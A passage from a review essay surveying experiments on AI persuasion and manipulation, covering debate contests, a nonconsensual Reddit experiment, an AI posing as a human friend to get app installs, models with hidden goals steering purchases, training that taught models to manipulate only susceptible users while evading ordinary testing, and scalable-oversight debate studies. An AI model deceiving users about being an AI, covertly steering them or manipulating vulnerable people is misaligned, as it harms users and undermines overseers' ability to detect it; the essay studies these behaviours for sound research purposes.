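| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect is the sum of the last two columns, about 13 points in the first four rows. It averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The debaters, who had years of competitive experience, were 3.6 points ahead of a random crowd worker, a smaller gap than the one between the debaters and the AI.

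There is little sign that the human average hides a few exceptional persuaders. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, counting the returning debaters twice. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, so it could understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, only three of the 318 scores were clearly higher than the AI's, and chance alone would have produced about sixteen if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

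The AI also won over more opponents. Of the people who began by opposing the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the class of human persuader.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the humans catch up. They brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had been working from, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares debaters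 and AI within the first experiment. The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.)

This partially tests the argument that people adapt to better persuaders, and the result is discouraging. But eight hours is short, and the coaching was for persuaders. Listeners might learn to resist AI persuaders faster than debaters learn to imitate them.

### How much of the lead is volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. People talked with the restricted AI for as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so early departures don't explain the lost lead.

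The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect any further difference between human and AI persuaders. Listeners' ratings are consistent with this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it, but only about 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat. They also found the slowed AI more human than the unrestricted one.

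This explains a good deal, but the evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker than the evidence that volume in general does. Slowing the AI also reduced how much it wrote and how many claims it made, and no experiment varied the number of claims alone. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or something else in their conversations made up the difference.

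The reason that making more claims persuades people also matters for manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits this listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases the listener is responding to reasons. In the third she is responding to the number of arguments, which is much closer to bypassing her reasoning. The data can't distinguish between the three.

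The experiment's rules caused some of the human persuaders' disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI text, and the persuaders could not start typing until the listener had replied. A campaign worker with a folder of prepared answers would be faster than these debaters, but probably wouldn't write five times as many words.

### Whether listeners noticed false claims

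The number of claims also makes them harder to check. A typical 14-minute chat contains 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds. Even a listener motivated to check them all would need 37 minutes at one minute per claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the persuaders' messages with an automated system that extracted each claim and searched the web for evidence. The results were almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims predicted the persuasive effect less well than the total number of claims.

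The automated checker makes mistakes, which would push the correlation towards zero. The listeners were also paid survey participants who had no stake in the answer and had not been asked to look for errors, though ordinary questioners are seldom on guard either. How much false information a listener gets depends on the model, since some models in the experiment were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

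The researchers tested whether 14 traits of the listeners changed the size of the AI's lead, and two reliably did. One was the listener's starting opinion. The AI led by 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and by 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. The other trait, which is more relevant to the relative claim, was how much the listener already knew about the issue. The AI led by 7.0 points among the less informed and by 5.4 among the better informed.

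Those last two numbers measure how far the AI beat human persuaders, not how far it moved anyone, so they don't prove that less informed people are easier for an AI to move. Suppose the AI moved both groups by 13 points, while humans moved the less informed by 6.0 and the better informed by 7.6. The leads would be 7.0 and 5.4, but knowledge would have given no protection from the AI. The leads would be the same if the AI moved the less informed by 14 points and the better informed by 12, while humans moved them by 7.0 and 6.6, but in that case knowledge would have helped.

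So the result is consistent with the relative claim but gives it little support, and studies designed to compare listeners are a better test. The AI did keep a clear lead among people who knew more about the issue, but these were the better informed members of an online survey panel, not specialists arguing about their own field.

### Bigger models, personal data and facts

Whether the danger arrives suddenly or gradually depends partly on how persuasiveness grows as models improve. The best evidence on this is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and the information they had about the listener. They measured size by the amount of computing used in training, which was tens of thousands of times greater for the largest model than for the smallest.

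Persuasive effect rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The increase was about 1.8 points among open models that the researchers had all finished training in the same way, so that size was nearly the only difference. It was 0.3 points among models that companies had finished training in their own undisclosed ways, with a margin of error that included zero. The overall rise was gradual, with no sign of a level at which models suddenly become much more persuasive.

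Persuasiveness rises so slowly with model size that super-persuasion from size alone looks very far away. In the journal version, Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of the time at 10.6 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, doubling that would take more than four million times the computing. Extrapolating a straight line that far is unreliable, and models also improve in ways other than size. But if the danger does begin with a sudden jump, the jump will have to come from something these experiments didn't measure.

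How a company finishes a model's training affected persuasion more than the model's size did. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released about seven months apart, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points. The researchers also trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would shift the listener most. Each time, the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the researchers' system sent the one with the best prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, of the kind that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for the companies' own leading models.

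The technique affects who can mislead people. A cheap method that makes a small model as persuasive as a much larger one puts that ability within reach of a scammer or a minor political movement. If persuasive ability came only from model size, a few companies would hold it and could limit its use.

Personal information made the AI only slightly more persuasive. Giving the AI the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training it on data that included age, politics and party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The courtroom model implies that such information should help more, but a short profile and a chat of at most ten turns may reveal too little about a listener.

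Of the instructions the researchers compared, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for an AI told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Some approaches that psychologists recommend, such as recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to give information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

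The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, without anyone instructing it to lie. A developer who rewards a model for changing minds, and doesn't check how it does so, can therefore expect some of the added persuasion to come with more false claims. Listeners in the 2026 experiments mostly failed to notice them.

### Donations, and the months afterwards

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their 2026 series with an experiment that measured donations of real money, because people give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with a canvasser, the AI or a control partner, could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about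 21p more after talking to the AI. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

The result is striking because the canvassers do this task for a living. However, they had to work by typed chat, where they could not rely on rapport, tone of voice or a friendly face. It is also easier to give away a pound just received as a bonus than to commit to a monthly direct debit.

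In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone. Five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues again. For those people's conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people did with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later.

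A shift of 2 points on a 100-point scale, most of a year after a single quarter-hour chat, is a lot for one conversation. The opinions of somebody who talks to the same chatbot every day might never have time to drift back, though nobody has tested this yet. But the effect is far from super-persuasion. The chatbot left more than half of its opponents unconverted on policy questions where they had little at stake, and it lost about six-sevenths of its effect by the following autumn. The oracle's guard would presumably be harder to persuade than these volunteers.

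AI has therefore surpassed the best human persuaders in text, with no sudden change in how easily people are persuaded. Only a threshold set at super-persuasion has yet to be crossed. Practical constraints also limit how many people an AI persuader can reach, and for how long.

### The Reddit experiment

Everybody in these experiments had agreed to take part, but in November 2024 a team with approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee began testing AI on people who had not. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract from 2025, describes the experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind.

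For four months, accounts run mostly by AI replied to 1,061 posts. For each reply, the system wrote 16 drafts and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. One version of the AI saw only the post. A second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts and comments. A third had been trained on replies that had earned deltas.

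| Source of the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with guessed personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on past winning replies | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The human figure is easy to beat because it counts every direct reply, including lazy ones. A more useful comparison is with seasoned users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The AI with personal details had a higher success rate than about 98% of them. According to the abstract, this is close to levels that experts associate with existential risk from AI. That interpretation depends on ranking the AI against other persuaders, which doesn't show how often people resisted. Even the best version earned a delta less than one time in five, from people who had come to the forum to hear the other side.

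The numbers have other weaknesses. More than half of the posts had since been deleted, so the researchers dropped them, which left 478. The system skipped posts that needed knowledge of recent events, where the AI would have done worse. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and nobody asked the posters months later what they believed. The personal details made almost no difference, in line with the 2025 study.

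The forum's moderators and many outside researchers condemned the experiment when they learned of it in 2025. The posters had not consented, and did not know that they were arguing with a machine or that software was guessing their ethnicity and politics. The team did not publish the full study, so other researchers have only a short abstract and can't properly examine the results. Still, the experiment is one of the few tests on people who weren't paid to take part. The posters could also take their time and read rival replies, which should have made it easier to catch a bad argument. According to the abstract, no user ever suggested that the comments came from an AI.

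### A week with a false friend

The last experiment is about trust rather than argument. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficked into the job. In one division they studied, 87% of the staff did nothing but make contact and build trust, mostly by following scripts. All 34 insiders asked about AI used ChatGPT daily at work to translate, polish and draft messages.

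To test whether AI could do the trust-building alone, the researchers told 22 volunteers that they would be texting two strangers for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was an AI, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed not to reveal that it was one. The system broke its messages into bursts, added typos, waited before answering and went offline at night. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fake investment platform.

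Of the volunteers, 46% installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. They also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive".

The percentages represent only ten people and four. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so the apps may explain some of the difference. In *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, Prada (2026) wrote in Vice that the AI had beaten a "human scammer", but the human partners were recruits from a university with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much more desperate reasons to succeed. Syndicates still give the final stage, when the money changes hands, to their most skilled human staff.

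Despite its faults, the experiment shows an AI winning without piling up facts, which the political experiments leave out. The AI was attentive and showed interest throughout the conversation. Its wide knowledge made some volunteers suspicious, but they dropped their doubts when it gave an ordinary excuse, such as typing between work projects. Most of the volunteers had university degrees, but this did not help them, because they did not know who was writing to them. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which.

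Asking the AI directly would not have helped them either. Gressel and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same instructions to stay in character, then asked them five questions like "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. The models denied being AI every time.

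## Experiments comparing how different listeners respond

To test the relative claim, researchers need an answerer that gives bad advice and a measure of how the listeners differ. Experiments in medicine, shopping, finance and fraud come closer to this than the persuasion contests do, because they include advice that is bad for the listener.

### Experts given wrong advice

Radiologists make a good test case because a mammogram has a correct reading and years of experience are easy to count. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made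 the supposed AI look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the advice was right | Correct readings when it was wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did almost equally well with good advice, so a trial that included only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the advice was bad, the veterans were right more than twice as often as the beginners, which fits the relative claim. But they got more than half of those scans wrong, and the middle group did barely better than the beginners. The groups were small, so the exact percentages could easily be off.

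The experiment also shows that an answerer can mislead people without any ability of its own. The sham product couldn't read a mammogram or argue for its reading. Its label and ten correct suggestions were enough to make the radiologists underestimate the chance of an error, which is *p* in the earlier calculation of whether a check is worth making.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It also cites findings that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer doesn't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

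Real AI systems also mislead specialists. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the AI's help.

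In 48 cases, however, the physician started with the right answer and CORA's was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or about a third.

Physicians had some reason to defer to CORA. Of the 219 cases in which only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 171. A physician who always adopted CORA's answer would have scored 87.5%, better than the 82.6% the group reached using its own judgement. A sensible expert could learn from this to defer, and would then accept the wrong answers too. This habit would make it easy for the company behind a generally accurate system to get a few slanted answers accepted.

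The physicians also judged whether each source CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and they found none of its sources supportive, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive sources at random. Physicians who already partly believed an answer may have read its source more generously, although they were told to judge the two separately. Still, the result suggests that experts resist wrong answers partly by checking the sources, and that a source that appears to support a wrong answer can mislead them even when they check.

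The study included no laypeople, so it can't show how much worse a patient would have done. In the radiology experiment, even the beginners were trained readers. The gap between professionals and the public is far larger than any gap these studies measured, and the benefit of medical training may be larger too.

### Choices that need little expertise

A different kind of experiment gives ordinary people a bad adviser. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three invented situations each. Some had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others had to decide how to respond to low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product with an expensive subscription, or blaming oneself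 for everything.

Participants rated a set of options, chatted with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers gave the AI one of three sets of instructions. One version was only meant to help, another had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

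| Share of decisions | Helpful AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI with a hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

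(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the first figure, but the results section and the detailed table both give 28.3%.)

Nearly all the harm came from the AI's hidden goal, and adding the tactics had no further effect on people's decisions. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of the people who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about motives, compared with 13% for the version without them. Most participants in every group called the AI helpful.

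Sabour and colleagues then looked for traits that made people more likely to switch to a harmful option. They estimated 26 effects for the purchases and the same 26 for the emotional problems, including those of education, age, personality, trust in AI and familiarity with the topic. Two of the 52 were statistically significant at the 5% level. People with low self-esteem made worse purchases, and people who felt strongly bound by social norms and by duties to return favours made better choices about the emotional problems. Chance alone would produce two or three such results, so neither is convincing. Education and familiarity with the topic made no detectable difference.

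This seems to be evidence against the relative claim, but the test was weak. Each domain included only about half of the 233 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The analysis also estimated a single effect for each trait across all three versions of the AI, so a trait that protected people only from the manipulative versions would have been hard to detect. For good ethical reasons, the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, some of whom may be among the easiest to mislead.

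Prior knowledge also played little role in this design. The researchers chose purchases that need minimal expertise and invented unbranded products, so nobody could already know them. The on-screen description was enough to work out the best choice. For example, anybody could see that one of the harmful products cost more than the stated budget.

When the AI had a hidden goal, people switched to a harmful purchase about 60% of the time. It had no secret facts, and checking its advice took little more than rereading the options. The AI's greater skill at argument could still support the view that manipulation depends on the gap between answerer and questioner, but if a gap in knowledge were the main cause, the effect should have been much smaller. Trust is a simpler explanation, since people who ask an assistant for help with a purchase don't expect it to work against them.

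### Subject and country

The Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues are much larger and cover three topics and three countries. All used Gemini 3 Pro. The table below shows the percentage of people who initially disagreed with the persuader but ended up on the persuader's side. Most of the percentages come directly from the paper's counts, but the 49% is approximate.

| Subject | Read slanted information cards | Chatted with an AI that had a covert goal but orders not to deceive | Chatted with an AI told to manipulate |
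|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI easily beat the cards in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. In health, it did no better than the cards when it was instructed not to deceive. One reason is that the health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. The model's safety training may also have made it stick closely to its instructions, and people found it repetitive on health. When it was instructed not to deceive, they rated its knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance, which may be why they resisted it on health.

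Changes in behaviour were smaller. In the finance task, 62% of the people who talked to the manipulative AI staked bonus money on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the health task, about 10% of people in each group gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. In the policy task, the AI made people somewhat more willing to sign a petition but had no detectable effect on donations.

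On policy topics, 30.3% of the manipulative AI's replies used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, compared with 8.8% of replies from the AI told not to deceive. However, the two AIs changed about the same number of people's minds.

Listeners who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be won over. Talk that vilified other people, or made listeners doubt their surroundings, was associated with more change. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because a listener is already resisting, which would make guilt seem to fail even if it helped a little. The researchers also relied on another AI to identify the tactics, and it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

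The studies covered 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. People in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while people in Britain and the United States differed from each other in only 5 of 14. On health and policy, people in India were more likely to act on their final view, for example by donating, but less likely to have strengthened the view they started with.

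The comparisons between countries pooled all participants, including those who had only read cards, so some of the difference may come from how people answer surveys or spend a bonus. The policies and some of the investment funds also differed by country. The comparisons therefore don't show that AI misleads people more easily in one country than another, but they suggest that the results of the persuasion experiments with British adults may not hold elsewhere.

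### Older adults and phishing

Older people are the group most often described as vulnerable to fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 senior volunteers from two organisations in California. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails. Each received one to three messages with a link, and anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the study.

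Twelve of the 108 volunteers (11%) clicked. The researchers sent 268 emails, so about one in 22 succeeded. Meta's model got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got 3 from 83 and Claude got 1 from 22, while DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models confidently. Volunteers who expect odd emails and receive several in a few days are probably warier than usual, so the rate outside the study could be higher.

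The study had no younger group, so it can't show whether age mattered. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of the people who received fully AI-written emails clicked, as did 54% of those who received emails by human experts and 12% of a control group. The AI-written emails in that study drew on information about each recipient, whereas the seniors received messages from templates, so the difference between 54% and 11% is more likely to reflect the emails than the people. To find out whether age matters, someone would need to send the same messages to older and younger people.

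One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician. He told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

Older people can also suffer more harm even if they are no easier to mislead. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures for 2024 in which about 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud, an average of about $33,000 each. A trick that works equally often on a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old may cost the 75-year-old a large part of her retirement savings, which she has little time to earn back.

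### Friendliness, checking and conviction

If trust explains much of the harm, a friendlier manner should make the same false answer more convincing. Researchers at Penn State tested this in 2026 with a fake AI health assistant and 477 people who did not know it would give them false information. It claimed, for example, that ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some participants got a warm version that made small talk, remembered details about them and typed out its answers gradually. Others got a flat version that replied instantly and impersonally.

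Digital Trends reports that people trusted the warm version more, even when it was wrong. S. Shyam Sundar, who led the research, thinks a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines are too rigid to make real judgements, so they stop examining what they hear. Both versions gave people false health information, so the gap in knowledge can't explain why people found one more believable. The published account doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say how much manner matters compared with knowledge.

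The same experiment tested a button that let people verify a chatbot's claim. Seeing the button alone made almost no difference to their trust, but those who clicked it and compared the claim with real evidence trusted the chatbot much less afterwards. The clickers may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button probably explains only part of the drop in trust. Given a free choice, half the participants didn't click, even though the question was about their health and checking took one click. The effort of checking therefore can't fully explain misplaced trust.

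Strong conviction may not protect people either. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk over 2,000 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The effect appeared even among people who said the theory was important to who they were.

The failure of identity-based resistance seems to count against the idea that some listeners are much harder to move, but the relative claim is about the ability to spot a misleading answer, not commitment to a belief. The AI knew far more about the evidence than most believers did, so the gap in knowledge could well explain its success. It also persuaded people mainly with accurate facts, and a fact-checker who examined a sample of its claims found almost all of them true. To test whether an AI can mislead the same kind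 of listeners, an experiment would have to make it argue for the false side.

### Answerers that treat people differently

The studies so far gave different people roughly the same answerer, but an answerer can also become less reliable for the people least able to notice. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. A short biography before each question described the supposed user as well or poorly educated and as a native or non-native speaker of English.

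All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clearest for Claude Opus and too small to distinguish from chance for GPT-4. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers got the worst answers overall. Country mattered less than education, although Claude did markedly worse for a highly educated user from Iran than with no biography.

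Claude also declined to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated users with a foreign background, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. A refusal isn't misleading in itself, since the user knows she has no answer. The lower accuracy is more serious because she has no reason to doubt the wrong answers she gets.

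An invented example shows why this widens the gap. Suppose an answerer is wrong 10% of the time for an expert who catches half of its errors, so she accepts a wrong answer 5% of the time. If it is wrong 15% of the time for a novice who catches one error in ten, he accepts a wrong answer 13.5% of the time. If it were as accurate for him as for her, his figure would be 9%. The modest drop in accuracy adds to the trouble he already has catching errors.

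Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a possible cause. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and raters who know little about a topic tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem to know less.

Most of the study's biographies were written by AI and relied on stereotypes, which may have exaggerated the results. The models it tested are now old, and people rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question. But chatbots that remember past conversations do learn personal details about their users, which is why the researchers thought the problem might grow.

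Training on users' approval can have a worse effect. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from users simulated by other language models. Some of these users would reward manipulation or deception, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Extra safety training helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

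A model trained on user approval can learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible. This is the most direct way for the answerer's side to produce manipulation that depends on the gap with the questioner, and it needs no superhuman ability. Ordinary testing could easily miss it. If 2% of users were susceptible, a random sample of 20 would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Real people are harder to classify from a few messages, and their feedback is rarer and noisier, so the training signal would be weaker. Companies also don't train on raw approval alone.

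### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments varies both the answerer's strength and the listener's knowledge. Dratsch and colleagues varied the listeners' experience but used no actual AI. Sabour and colleagues used one model, as did the Google team. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models in 2025, but their 2026 finding about better informed listeners concerns only the AI's lead over human persuaders.

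A direct test would vary the model's ability and the listener's knowledge independently. Researchers would take, say, three models of clearly different strength and have each one argue for a mixture of true and false answers. Without the true answers, a listener who rejects everything would look well protected. Each listener would first take a test on the topic, since education is a poor measure of how well someone knows the subject. The models would take the same test so that researchers could compare their scores with the listeners'.

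If the relative claim is right, equal gaps between answerer and listener should produce equal risk. In the toy model earlier, an answerer rated 200 points above the listener misleads them 76% of the time, whether the ratings are 1800 and 1600 or 2200 and 2000. If the threshold claim is right, the listener's knowledge should matter little, and all three models should mostly fail to mislead until one passes the best human experts. If trust matters most, neither the model's strength nor the listener's score should predict much, but changing the answerer's manner or reputation should affect how often listeners are misled.

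Several details would make the test more convincing:

- Each listener should face some topics that she knows well and others that she doesn't. Comparing a person with herself removes differences in personality, trust and caution.
- Researchers could teach half of the listeners about the topic beforehand. Knowledge that people already have goes along with age, income and much else, so only a random lesson can show that knowledge itself protects them.
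- Some listeners should have time and a search engine, and others neither, to show how much the means of checking matter.
- The answerer's name, tone and speed should stay the same for every model, or the friendliest one may look like the most capable.

The sample would have to be large but feasible. Suppose a model misleads 40% of novices and 30% of experts. If each person makes one decision, a study needs about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing three models would take a little over 2,100 people, about a fifth as many as the Google team recruited.

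The Google studies already include part of what such a test needs. In the finance task, participants answered standard questions about interest, inflation and the risk of holding a single company's shares, and everyone also answered questions about their skill with AI. Akbulut and colleagues aim to publish their data, which could show whether people who understood investments were harder to persuade to make a bad one. The data cover only one model, so they can't show how risk changes as answerers improve.

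## Experiments in which a weaker judge faces a stronger answerer

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have come closer to a direct test. In their experiments, a judge who knows less than the answerer decides whether an answer is right. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often the judge accepts a wrong one. That count measures the danger better than a change of opinion does, because people may have good reasons to change their minds.

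### Cotra's sandwich

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed the design that many of these experiments follow. Her starting point was the language model GPT-3, which had probably absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Cotra wanted to know how people who knew less than such a model could get the best advice out of it.

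Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using whatever aids the researchers can devise, and the experts judge whether it succeeded. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay out of the training entirely, because otherwise the method would depend on expertise that nobody will have once AI outdoes every expert. Another commenter suggested an easy way to create the less capable group: give people who could do the task too little time or too few facts. Many later experiments did one or the other.

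Cotra also considered what happens when a model passes the best humans, which is where the threshold claim places the danger. She saw "no particular reason" for a method that had worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability to fail when models went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better, though this was an expectation rather than a finding. She conceded that her proposal doesn't address the most frightening case, a model that behaves well under supervision and turns harmful afterwards, but she hoped that researchers would meet milder versions of it first.

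One commenter argued that people had faced this problem for centuries before AI. When a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, she knows what she wants but not the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Still, he argued, an owner who also knows the law gets a better contract.

### One adviser or two

Early experiments used reading comprehension because hiding the text is an easy way to keep a judge ignorant. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote convincing explanations for a right answer and a wrong one. Reading both explanations did not help judges who had not read the full text choose between the answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments,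 and the judges did about as well with the arguments as without them.

Later researchers compared this format, called debate, with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Consultancy is closer to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could draw on a passage hidden from the judge, but the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains from debate in mathematics, coding and logic. So a second adviser seems to help mainly by bringing out evidence that the judge couldn't see.

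*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft policy and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant picked the statement she believed, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue about it, and picked again. In the debates, two copies of the model took opposite sides, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

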